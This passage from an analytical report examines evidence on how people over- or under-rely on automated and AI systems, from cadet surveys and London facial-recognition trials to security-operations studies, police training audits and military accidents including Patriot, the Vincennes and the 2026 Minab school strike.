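Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had supposedly had extensive testing and in 4.6% when it was still in training, while the public barely distinguished between the two. The study's summary tables give higher overall rates, so only the contrast is safe to use. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged confidence. Using information about testing is sensible, but the advice was equally unreliable under both descriptions. The cadets were responding to a claim about accuracy, as an operator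 might respond to a manufacturer's brochure, and a false claim could mislead the people who pay most attention to it.

### What senior officers say they would trust

For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about what would make them trust military AI. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. The survey was a conjoint experiment, meaning that the technology's features varied randomly across descriptions so that he could estimate how much each feature affected trust. In *Trust but Verify*, published by the Modern War Institute, Lushenko describes what appears to be the same survey and reports nearly 100 usable responses from a convenience sample.

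On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. Trust averaged 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths affected trust most, and it fell to 0.47 when they were highest. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Whether an adversary had adopted the technology made no clear difference.

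Lushenko argues that these results contradict the idea that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. The results show that officers form discriminating opinions of a system when they are given a list of its properties. Operators rarely have such a list, and before they act, they can't know how many civilians will die. Stated trust may also be a poor predictor of behaviour, as Ranes and colleagues found with army aviators.

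It is not entirely clear what kind of decision the officers had in mind. The scenario concerns a technology that the army uses in combat, but Lushenko applies the answers to strategic decisions, reasoning that officers probably weigh the same considerations at every level of war. The earlier account presents the answers as opinions about battlefield technology, which seems closer to what the officers read.

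Modern War Institute reports a follow-up with nearly 500 cadets from the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at ordinary universities. These cadets trusted AI more than senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially when these contributed most to the mission. This doesn't directly contradict the West Point study, which compared cadets with the public rather than with senior officers. But it does make it risky to generalise that officer training produces caution about AI.

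### Fatigue, orders, staffing and silent systems

The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short to study fatigue and probably too short to produce the kind of complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues observed. Participants also received no feedback after practice, so they had little chance to learn how good the advice was. Lushenko likewise notes that his survey did not recreate the lack of sleep and anxiety of a real crisis.

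These experiments hardly test the effects of understaffing. Participants could take as long as they needed to identify each aircraft, no queue built up, and they had no radio to monitor or colleague to cover for. To study understaffing, researchers could show cadets the same aircraft at different rates, with and without a second task, and compare how much their error rates rise.

Participants also had no orders to follow, and they could disagree with the adviser without permission or a written explanation. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures could direct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case senior commanders would be at fault. They suggest studying this with team experiments. A useful version would vary whether a superior had already endorsed the AI's answer, since a cadet who readily overrules software may be much more hesitant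 to overrule a colonel. Investigations of real targeting decisions offer better evidence on pressure from superiors than a survey can.

The aircraft task cannot measure omission errors either. When participants received no advice, they were told that their team couldn't reach them, and they had no chance to reconsider. In an air-defence post, operators may take the absence of an alert as a sign that an aircraft is harmless. Researchers could recreate this by having the AI flag only the aircraft it classifies as hostile and leave some hostile aircraft unflagged. The cadets' low rate of commission errors does not show how many of those aircraft they would miss.

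## Operators observed at work, and audits of staffing and training

Between 2016 and 2019 the Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of live facial recognition in London. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed the last six from the control room and the street. Their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* describes officers dealing with failing radios, colleagues who disagreed, and a crowd that kept moving while they decided, difficulties that participants in a survey experiment don't face.

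### Forty-two alerts in London

The system raised 46 alerts. Fussey and Murray left out three from before the street teams were in place and one repeat alert for a person police had already stopped. Officers rejected 16 of the other 42 alerts and tried to stop the people flagged in the remaining 26. They lost four of them in the crowd and checked the identity of the other 22.

| Trials | Alerts analysed | Rejected | Lost in the crowd | Checked, wrong match | Checked, right match |
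|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, summer 2018 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Soho, December 2018 | 14 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Romford, early 2019 | 23 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| All six | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

The force's stated standard was the balance of probability, so officers should have accepted an alert only if they thought it more likely right than wrong. Only eight of the 22 matches they checked were right, well under half. This result doesn't prove automation bias, because nobody recorded how the officers would have judged the two faces without an alert.

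The order of the decisions is better evidence of over-reliance. Officers accepted the first seven alerts in a row, and six of those were wrong. Nobody overruled the software until midway through the third trial, when the system matched a passer-by to a much older woman. From then on, officers rejected 16 of the remaining 35 alerts.

Fussey and Murray saw officers become more confident in their own judgement as the trials went on. What managers told officers may also have affected their behaviour. Briefings always stressed human discretion, but at an early one an officer also said the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". Such claims later became rarer. Watchlists, locations and equipment also changed between trials, so the change in officers' behaviour has several possible causes.

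Rejecting more alerts also increased the risk of missing correct matches. In two of the eight correct matches, officers in the control room had rejected the alert or were about to. In Soho, one officer concluded that the age difference ruled out a match, but a colleague had already left the van and stopped the person, who turned out to be wanted. In Romford, street officers stopped and arrested someone whose alert the control room had rejected. Officers may have wrongly rejected other alerts, but nobody checked the identity of the people in the 16 cases where officers took no action.

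Raising the software's alert threshold may be a simpler improvement than sharpening human judgement. The software raised an alert at a similarity score of 0.55 or above, as its manufacturer recommended. In Soho and Romford, every alert that an identity check proved wrong scored 0.60 or less. Only seven of the 37 alerts scored higher, and six of those were correct (officers rejected the other). A threshold of 0.61 would have spared nine people a needless stop but missed two correct matches. It would also have removed more errors than the officers did in Romford. However, a threshold chosen after seeing the results will look better than it is, so a force would have to test it on new data.

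### Seconds to decide, and a second opinion that only added stops

In Stratford, officers stood so close to the cameras that a matched person reached them within seconds. This made people easier to catch but left the control room almost no time to compare the pictures. During one Soho trial, the radios and tablets both failed, and an officer very quickly decided to go after a man on foot. The match was wrong, and a later review found important differences between the two pictures that the officer had not had time to study.

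Alerts also came in bursts. The last Romford trial produced 16 alerts in under seven hours, fewer than three an hour, but three of them arrived within four minutes. The control room was still dealing with one when the next appeared, and had nobody free to radio it through. A street officer with a handheld device stopped the person anyway, and the match was wrong. The control room had plenty of capacity on average but not during the burst, which is the queueing problem on a small scale. Even under this pressure, it rejected the last alert of the burst, and it rejected two more about a quarter of an hour later.

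Long quiet periods may make officers too ready to accept an alert. One Stratford trial lasted ten hours and produced a single alert. Fussey and Murray describe how quickly the bored officers became active when it came. They accepted the alert, which was wrong. One case can't show whether officers accept more alerts after long inactivity, and Fussey and Murray suggest measuring this.

Street officers were supposed to use the handheld devices as a second check, comparing the picture with the person in front of them before acting on the control room's decision. But the devices received each alert at the same time as the control room, and they also listed candidates who scored below the threshold. In the last trial, street officers made the decisive choice to stop someone at least five times, and they were right twice. They often overruled decisions not to stop a person but never overruled a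 decision to stop one.

When either of two officers can order a stop, a second opinion can only add stops. For example, if each officer accepts 60% of wrong matches and they judge independently, 84% of wrong matches would lead to a stop, compared with 36% if both had to agree. The control room followed a similar rule, sending someone to intervene when its own officers disagreed. Fussey and Murray call this a "presumption to intervene". In one of the wrong stops, five plainclothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform and led him by the wrists into a side street. The control room later judged the match not credible.

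Operators could not have prevented some needless stops, however carefully they compared faces. In Romford, the software and the officers correctly identified a person on the watchlist, but the list was out of date and the courts had already dealt with that person's case.

### What police forces have published since

False alerts have since fallen from 87.5% of the Metropolitan Police's alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to South East Londoner. The force's own *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. Over the same period, the system scanned more than three million faces and falsely matched ten people, Reuters reported in May 2026. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* adds that eight of the ten were black and that police did not stop four of them.

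Better software and settings probably explain most of this improvement, because officers can only respond to false alerts, not reduce their number. There is no sign that officers have become better at responding. Police recently stopped six of the ten people whom the system falsely matched, so they avoided a stop in 40% of cases. In the earlier trials, officers rejected at most 16 of 30 wrong alerts (53%), excluding people they lost in the crowd. Ten recent cases are too few to make this difference meaningful, and police may have failed to stop some of the other four people for reasons other than good judgement.

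The force stresses that no false alert has led to an arrest. Arrests are a narrow measure of harm, because the identity check after a stop is meant to be the last safeguard and doesn't always work quickly. Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom the system misidentified in 2024, showed officers several identity documents. They still held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, according to South East Londoner.

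Two recent trials show how much an alert's reliability depends on who walks past the camera. In Croydon, south London, fixed cameras scanned 470,000 faces between October 2025 and March 2026. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports 173 arrests and one false alert. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces in London, with one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition.

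Both systems therefore gave about two false alerts per million faces, though each rate is based on only one case, so the true rates could differ a good deal. An officer in Croydon had excellent reason to believe an alert, but a rail officer had much less, unless the rail system also made correct matches that led to no arrest. A force that trains its staff on Croydon's results and then sends them to a railway station would be teaching them to trust the alerts there too much.

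The officers of 2018 saw mostly wrong matches and eventually learned to reject them. Croydon's reliability may create a different problem, because officers who see one false alert alongside 173 arrests get hardly any practice at rejecting wrong matches. Parasuraman and colleagues expected complacency to cause trouble in these conditions. Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon* notes that officers can monitor these cameras remotely, which might be calmer than working in a van but also takes them further from the person they are judging.

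Published counts of arrests and false alerts leave out misses. Biometric Update reports that a Cambridge test in Essex measured misses by having paid actors walk past the cameras. The software identified 50.7% of those on the watchlist at the threshold police used. Essex Police had earlier reported one false match in 383,000 scans, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. A system can evidently produce almost no false alerts and still miss about half the people it is looking for. It would seem accurate to the officer at the screen, who would not see the misses.

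### Network analysts, in interviews and logs

Researchers have mostly studied network analysts by asking them about their work. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners in security operations centres and interviewed 21. The practitioners confirmed that their tools produced many false positives, which someone had to check by hand. The study collects opinions, so the 99% in its title is not a measured rate.

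Its more useful finding is that many of the alarms analysts called false positives were "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly detected an event that turned out to be legitimate in that organisation. An administrator who scans the company's own network at night may look just like an intruder. A more sensitive detector would still flag the scan, and only someone who knew about the administrator could dismiss it. Cutting experienced staff therefore removes the knowledge needed to check alarms quickly, as well as hours of labour.

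In *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, a review of existing research, Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) argue that the volume of alerts makes automation necessary, but that more automation raises the risk that analysts will stop looking for evidence to confirm or contradict its output. In a companion paper, *Humans and Automation* (2024), they note that analysts have reported that they missed, ignored and failed to act on critical alerts.

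That last observation is weaker evidence of automation bias than it seems. An analyst who ignores a critical alert is under-relying on the software. It would be over-reliance if a second tool had ranked the alert as unimportant and the analyst had believed the ranking. Both mistakes leave the same unread alert in the log, so an employer might mistake distrust for over-reliance and train analysts to trust the software even less.

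Analysts may not want to check a machine's work. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts about two stages of responding to an incident. The analysts preferred tasks to be either entirely human or fully automated and had little desire for anything in between. Human review of AI output falls in between. The survey gives managers a reason to expect that checking will be the first task dropped when a shift is understaffed, though it doesn't show that analysts check badly.

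Logs of how analysts use language models look somewhat more reassuring. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at one security company made over ten months. The analysts mostly asked the model to explain commands and technical data or to help with wording. They asked for an outright recommendation or verdict in only about 4% of queries. They chose when to consult the model and made the decisions themselves.

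However, a wrong explanation of a command can mislead an analyst as badly as a wrong verdict, and query logs don't show whether anyone checked the answer. The result also applies to a tool that responds only when asked, so it may generalize poorly to software that sorts the queue and attaches a verdict to each alert before an analyst sees it, as Microsoft's phishing agent does.

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) studied whether working analysts can explain their triage decisions. If analysts cannot say why they closed an alert, supervisors and auditors cannot easily tell whether they considered it carefully or dismissed it without thinking.

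### Covert tests at US checkpoints

Airports are one of the few settings where inspectors regularly look for omission errors. Staff of the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security pose as passengers and try to take mock weapons and explosives through checkpoints run by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA).

The public learns very little about the results. In 2015 ABC News reported leaked results showing that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests. After another round in 2017, the inspector general published a short summary that named weaknesses in screener performance, equipment and procedures. The detailed results are classified or restricted, but press reports put the failure rate that year at around 80%.

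These figures are alarming but reveal little about how people work with detection software. A tester may get through because the scanner missed the object, the screener dismissed a correct alarm, or a colleague searched poorly afterwards. The public summary lists all three kinds of weakness but not how much each contributed or how many screeners were on duty. A detailed list of failures would help an attacker, which is a fair reason for secrecy, but an inspector could publish the share of misses that followed a correct alarm without revealing which objects got through.

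### Training that few can remember and some forces do not record

The newest records on training come from British police and concern retrospective facial recognition, in which an investigator compares a picture from a crime with stored custody photographs. Police request more than 300,000 of these comparisons a year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. The article describes a 2026 inspection and a Home Office survey of 779 users of the national database. Nearly two-thirds of those users could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of the users were wrong or unsure about this.

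The 779 respondents were 13% of eligible users, and people who answer a survey about facial recognition may be more interested in it than their colleagues. If so, the real level of knowledge is lower. Some respondents who didn't recall a course may have taken one, but forgotten training is unlikely to help anyone reject a wrong match.

HMICFRS's summary, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, says that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a possible match. Biometric Update reports that less experienced investigators were also more likely to request searches, so the people most likely to use the software were among those least likely to know its limits. Experienced detectives may request fewer searches because they have other ways to identify a suspect, but a force that loses them to budget cuts will rely more on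 both newcomers and the software.

Inspectors found only a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology and took inappropriate action. That would be more comforting if forces had been looking for such cases. National rules require each force to audit 1% of its search records. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* gives the results for England and Wales:

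| Result of the audit return | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the correct number of records | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor with no access to the database | 2 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

At most 12 of these 43 forces could show that they had examined enough records. Even a full audit would cover about 3,000 of 300,000 searches. An auditor who checks that the paperwork is complete may also never ask whether the investigator chose the right face.

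Live facial recognition did better in a separate set of audits by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* reports mixed results from five audits, and Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* lists staff training and senior oversight among the areas needing urgent attention. The police forces accepted all 107 recommendations at least in part. The ICO examined compliance with data protection law, so a good rating is not evidence that operators judge faces well.

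The regulator then audited the Metropolitan Police, the force with the most experience and the best published results. According to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*, the force does not refresh its training for live facial recognition and does not officially record how many staff complete it. Its false alert rate can be low despite poor training records because that rate depends mainly on the software. But without a record of who has had the training, the force cannot find out whether trained operators reject more wrong matches.

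The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) that seven law enforcement agencies had begun using commercial or non-profit facial recognition services without requiring staff to take training in facial recognition. The agencies ran about 60,000 searches while they had no such requirement. At the FBI, only ten of the 196 staff who used one service had completed the training that the bureau recommended. Most of these staff broke no rule because the training was not mandatory, and the fault lay with the agencies for buying access before deciding what users needed to know.

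GAO counted courses and searches but did not test whether trained staff made fewer mistakes. The lack of training is a proven management failure in these agencies, but its effect on the number of wrong identifications is unknown. A short course may achieve little, since Australian passport reviewers with daily practice did no better than students.

### Headcount, shortage and the missing link to errors

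Staffing figures mix headcounts with shortages. A headcount is the number of people an organisation employs, which it can take from its payroll. A shortage is the difference between that number and the number someone thinks it needs.

The best-known shortage figure comes from ISC2, a professional body for cybersecurity workers. In 2024 it estimated that the world had about 5.5 million such workers and needed another 4.8 million, which would mean increasing the workforce by nearly 90%. The estimate relies heavily on what people in the industry say their organisations need, so it includes posts that no employer has funded or advertised. ISC2 also sells training and certificates to these workers, so it has an interest in a large number. The figure may be a fair sign that analysts feel overstretched, but it doesn't measure how many alerts go unread.

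Managers and analysts in the same security operations centre (SOC) may disagree about what it lacks. Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed both groups for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* and found inherent disagreements that could make their centres less effective. A survey of managers alone could therefore misrepresent the analysts' workload.

Headcounts are firmer evidence, but it is often unclear what they mean for oversight. Computer Weekly describes the Metropolitan Police as greatly expanding its use of live facial recognition while preparing to lose 1,700 officers and staff. That total covers the whole force, and managers could protect the control rooms or even add people to them, so the figures suggest future understaffing but don't establish it. Judging the risk would require the number of operators per deployment, the number of alerts they receive in their busiest minutes,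 and their other duties. Fixed cameras also need fewer people to run the equipment, so a smaller team may be just as able to check each face.

None of these studies, audits or surveys links staffing levels to how often operators accept wrong AI output. Fussey and Murray come closest, noting that the control room lacked the capacity to deal with one alert in Romford. The claim that understaffing makes operators approve more errors therefore rests on queueing models and on laboratory experiments with time pressure and extra tasks. The inference is well supported, but nobody has measured the size of the effect in these workplaces, so managers have no figure for how many more wrong matches would get through after a 20% staffing cut.

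Police forces would struggle to measure from their ordinary records how understaffing affects operators' acceptance of wrong matches. If operators accepted 60% of wrong matches on a fully staffed shift and 80% on an understaffed one, a force would need about 80 wrong matches under each condition to detect the difference reliably. At ten wrong matches a year, the Metropolitan Police would need 16 years to collect enough, so it would have to plant false matches instead.

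Network-security teams could find out much sooner, because they handle far more alerts and usually log who closed each one and when. A centre could compare those logs with its staff rota, then have senior analysts reinvestigate a random sample of closed alerts from fully staffed and short-staffed shifts, without telling them which shift each alert came from. Short-staffed shifts often fall at night, when the alerts may also be different, so the centre would need to compare alerts of the same type.

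## Investigations of military accidents

Accident investigators examine one disastrous decision and try to work out what each person saw, knew and did, whereas audits count many decisions and seldom explain any of them. The best-documented military cases involve air-defence systems that predate modern AI, but they are still useful because the crew's job has changed little. Software classifies an object, and people decide within minutes or seconds whether to fire at it.

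### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, one hit a Royal Air Force Tornado and killed both crew members. In early April, another hit a US Navy F/A-18C and killed the pilot. Between these incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile, but nobody was hurt. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding counts the three incidents as a quarter of Patriot's 12 engagements in the war. The battery in the F-16 incident never fired. Without that incident, two of 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft.

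In 2004, the UK Ministry of Defence published the findings of its own inquiry into the Tornado's loss, which are detailed enough to reconstruct most of what happened.

1. The software classified the approaching Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight path met the criteria for one.
2. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply.
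3. The crew had about one minute to decide. They had little else to check, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they lacked a wider picture of the air traffic around them.
4. The crew accepted the classification and fired.

The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training concentrated on generic threats and gave them little practice in recognising false alarms. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

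Waiting was therefore the best check they had, but it was frightening because a real anti-radiation missile would have hit their own radar. Unlike the West Point cadets who identified aircraft in a survey, this crew had reason to think that wrongly calling the object friendly could kill them, so they needed less evidence to fire. In hindsight the alert was probably false, since Iraq's air force did not fly during the invasion, but on the fourth day the crew could not have known that it would stay grounded.

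The Patriot crew that shot down the F/A-18C faced a different machine error. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create a "ghost track", a false trajectory that looked like a ballistic missile's. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the battery to ready its launchers without realising that it was in automatic mode, and the software then fired without a further command. Unlike the loss of the Tornado, which involved a mistaken human approval, this was a failure to supervise the automatic system. Closer attention to the screen would probably not have exposed the ghost track.

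In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It described a series of failures, "some human and some machine", according to Kahn and colleagues, and judged that the system's operating philosophy, displays and software did not suit the mission. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot radars thus had millions of opportunities to misjudge a friendly aircraft. Because of the same base-rate problem that affects bag searches, even a very rare fault was likely to kill someone eventually.

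### Doctrine or procurement

Kahn and colleagues mainly blame how the Army organised its use of Patriot. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default mode, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Training was largely rote drills, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it. By contrast, the Navy had several qualified sailors help identify each radar track on its similar Aegis system, even when the system could do it alone, and their 1991 training manual included a warning that the identification equipment might malfunction.

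The same manual weakens the contrast somewhat. Although the Navy had taught sailors to doubt the equipment, it also told them to assume that a contact was an enemy if they were short of time and had received no correct identification response. A crew that followed this instruction would probably have fired at the Tornado too.

Ding looks for the causes much earlier, in how the Pentagon buys software. Under the usual "waterfall" method, a contractor settles the requirements, then designs, builds and tests the system in sequence. Operators mostly see it near the end, when changes are expensive. Patriot had already had trouble telling friend from foe in training exercises, and pilots feared flying near the batteries because the radars locked on to them so often. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a robust fix.

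Ding relies heavily on John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for decades. Hawley recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. His tests showed that the interface made errors likely, but the Army had already paid for it and fielded it anyway. After the 2003 shootdowns, the laboratory began a project on the alertness of Patriot operators. The researchers ended up reviewing 20 years of the system's history and warned against blaming the crews too much.

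Hawley's work only partly supports Ding's view, however. He and his colleague Anna Mares traced the crews' apparent failings to decisions many people had made years earlier. These people included software engineers and testers, as Ding's theory predicts, but also trainers and unit commanders, whom Kahn and colleagues would blame.

Each explanation covers part of the evidence. Procurement best explains why a known identification fault was still present in 2003. It explains the ghost tracks less well, since Ding accepts that developers would have struggled to foresee them. Doctrine best explains why a battery could fire at a ghost track without a further human decision.

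More generally, the three accidents Ding cites are weak evidence of how much the waterfall method raised the risk. He says that military software development typically follows this method, so most systems that never had a serious accident presumably came from it too. He contrasts the accidents with software that a US Air Force team called Kessel Run developed in repeated small steps and that was used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. But planning an evacuation is very different from deciding whether to fire at an aircraft, and one success isn't enough to estimate how often software developed this way succeeds.

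When an army already has a flawed system in the field, commanders can change the default mode or the drills within weeks, while a redesign may take years. Crews can do nothing about some faults in the meantime. In the 1991 Gulf War, a timing error that built up over long hours of operation stopped a Patriot from intercepting a Scud missile, which killed 28 US soldiers in their barracks. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but nobody treated it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

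### The *Vincennes* and correct data

On 3 July 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed, but the crew reported a descending Iranian F-14 fighter, and the ship fired two missiles. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

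Kahn and colleagues present this as a case in which people trained to be sceptical of a system failed to use its correct output under extreme stress. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the *Stark*, a year earlier. Official investigators suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people unconsciously discard evidence that does not fit the event they expect.

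The display may have made that mistake much easier. It showed altitude but not whether the altitude was rising or falling, so the crew had to compare readings from different times in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier versions of the system, told Ding that he had argued loudly for an indicator of rising or falling altitude and lost. Crew members may also have mistaken the aircraft's decreasing distance for decreasing altitude.

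A reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway raises another possibility, that Aegis automatically replaced the airliner's track number, 4474, with one from a nearby ship and then reassigned 4474 to a US Navy aircraft coming in to land on a carrier. If so, a sailor who asked about 4474 got accurate data about the wrong aircraft, which really was descending.

The *Vincennes* is a case of under-reliance if someone saw the correct altitude and dismissed it, because that person rejected good output. In the other account, someone looked up the old track number and believed what the system displayed. Telling that person to trust Aegis more would not have saved the airliner, but an alert that the number had changed might have.

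### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

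The Pentagon has not published its inquiry either. The account below comes mostly from unnamed officials who described the findings to Bloomberg, which reported them first in an article that the Los Angeles Times carried. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, by Cohen for CNN, also relies on anonymous sources. Officials who took part in an inquiry know it well, but they may have reasons to stress some failures over others, and outsiders cannot check their account against the evidence.

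They describe a series of missed opportunities rather than one fatal decision.

| What might have stopped the strike | What happened, according to these accounts |
|---|---|
| An up-to-date target database | The site was still listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although walls had separated the school from the base by 2017 |
| An analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 | The analyst recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database |
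| Warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was out of date | Senior commanders bypassed them |
| Review by civilian-protection staff | None of these staff reviewed the site |
| The Maven targeting software | Some personnel expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it raised no objection that stopped the strike |

Problems with the target database long predate the AI software. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a database from the 1980s that still relies heavily on manual entries, with an automated replacement that is years late. People reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its entry. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

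The order for an overwhelming first attack then left less time to find such errors. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff had previously needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. The software, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data. It lets commanders identify a target and choose how to strike it in one system instead of eight or nine, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. This saves time, but it may also remove occasions when another person would have looked at the site.

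### Cuts to civilian-protection staff

The Pentagon expanded its civilian-protection teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021. These teams map the civilians around a target and suggest ways to attack it that endanger them less. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later dismantled most of the teams, cutting several by roughly 90% to fewer than 20 people in all. Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the Minab strike, had its team cut from ten people to one.

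If a first look at recent pictures of a site takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 sites would take about 167 hours. That is about two working days for ten people, or 21 for one person. The remaining employee could not have examined the opening day's targets in time, but the old team might have managed a basic check.

The officials say, however, that commanders had also decided not to involve these staff in planning and operations. Adding staff would not catch more errors if they never received the target list. Review by these staff had become routine but was not mandatory. It is uncertain whether it would have exposed this mistake, but the chance seems decent, because a 2018 commercial satellite image shows brightly painted walls and play markings beside a football pitch.

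The Minab case therefore connects staff cuts to a missing safeguard more directly than any of the audits of police forces or network-security teams. But it is a single case, and the missing staff were independent reviewers, not the operators of the AI system. It does not show how much more often a Maven operator would approve a wrong target when working with half the usual colleagues.

### What Maven did and did not do

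According to the officials, some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale information. They could not explain where this expectation came from. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

A person familiar with the work said that Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and that it had already caught some. This suggests that Maven did not perform this check before, which makes the company's denial more believable. It also makes the staff's mistake easier to understand, because they may have taken the lack of a warning as reassurance from a check that the software never ran. People familiar with Palantir's contracts said that military users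 often come to understand such software differently from what the contractual terms say.

CNN's account is hard to reconcile with this. Three sources told the network that senior officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The warnings were embedded in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, software did flag the problem and commanders overrode it. Both accounts could still be true if the warnings appeared in a different system from Maven, or if the staff who relied on Maven never saw the warnings their superiors had bypassed. The published reports do not establish whether either was the case.

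The remedy depends on the answer. If staff misunderstood Maven, training them on what it checks could help. If commanders knew the intelligence was old and proceeded anyway, the problem was their order, and training junior staff would do little. Requiring a senior officer to give a written reason before bypassing such a warning might do more.

Reports also differ on how much AI contributed to choosing targets. The Air Force Times reports that Maven generates strike packages, while Anthropic's language model Claude ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications. The New York Times (2026) describes a narrower role for Claude, saying it works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Neither account shows what either system did with the Minab entry.

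Other accounts attribute the mistake to people and their records. According to Just Security, the preliminary inquiry's central finding was that the Defense Intelligence Agency's target coding was outdated. An incorrect entry can lead to a disaster without any AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials misidentified the building and their databases failed to show the embassy's true location. The best-supported reading of Minab is that AI did not create the false information, but the speed it made possible and the trust some staff placed in it made the error less likely to be corrected.

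The military has also suggested that the site was confusing. In May, Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported that Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had called the investigation "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. The location explains why the compound was on a target list, but not why the school, which operated openly behind its own walls, was not distinguished from the rest of the compound. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence".

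In October 2026, Pentagon officials intended to hold back the report on the Iran school strike until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The inquiry's author had submitted a version to Centcom in April, but the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing. A House bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, so no deadline would apply while the Pentagon calls the work unfinished. The report appears to have still been unpublished in early December.

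### Israel's Lavender system

The most widely repeated claim about hurried military review comes from an April 2024 investigation of Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for the investigation, which appeared in +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he typically spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the person was a man.

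The officers also said that a manual check of several hundred names had found the software right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were wrongly marked. Confirming that a target is male would have caught few of these errors, because a civilian man would also pass.

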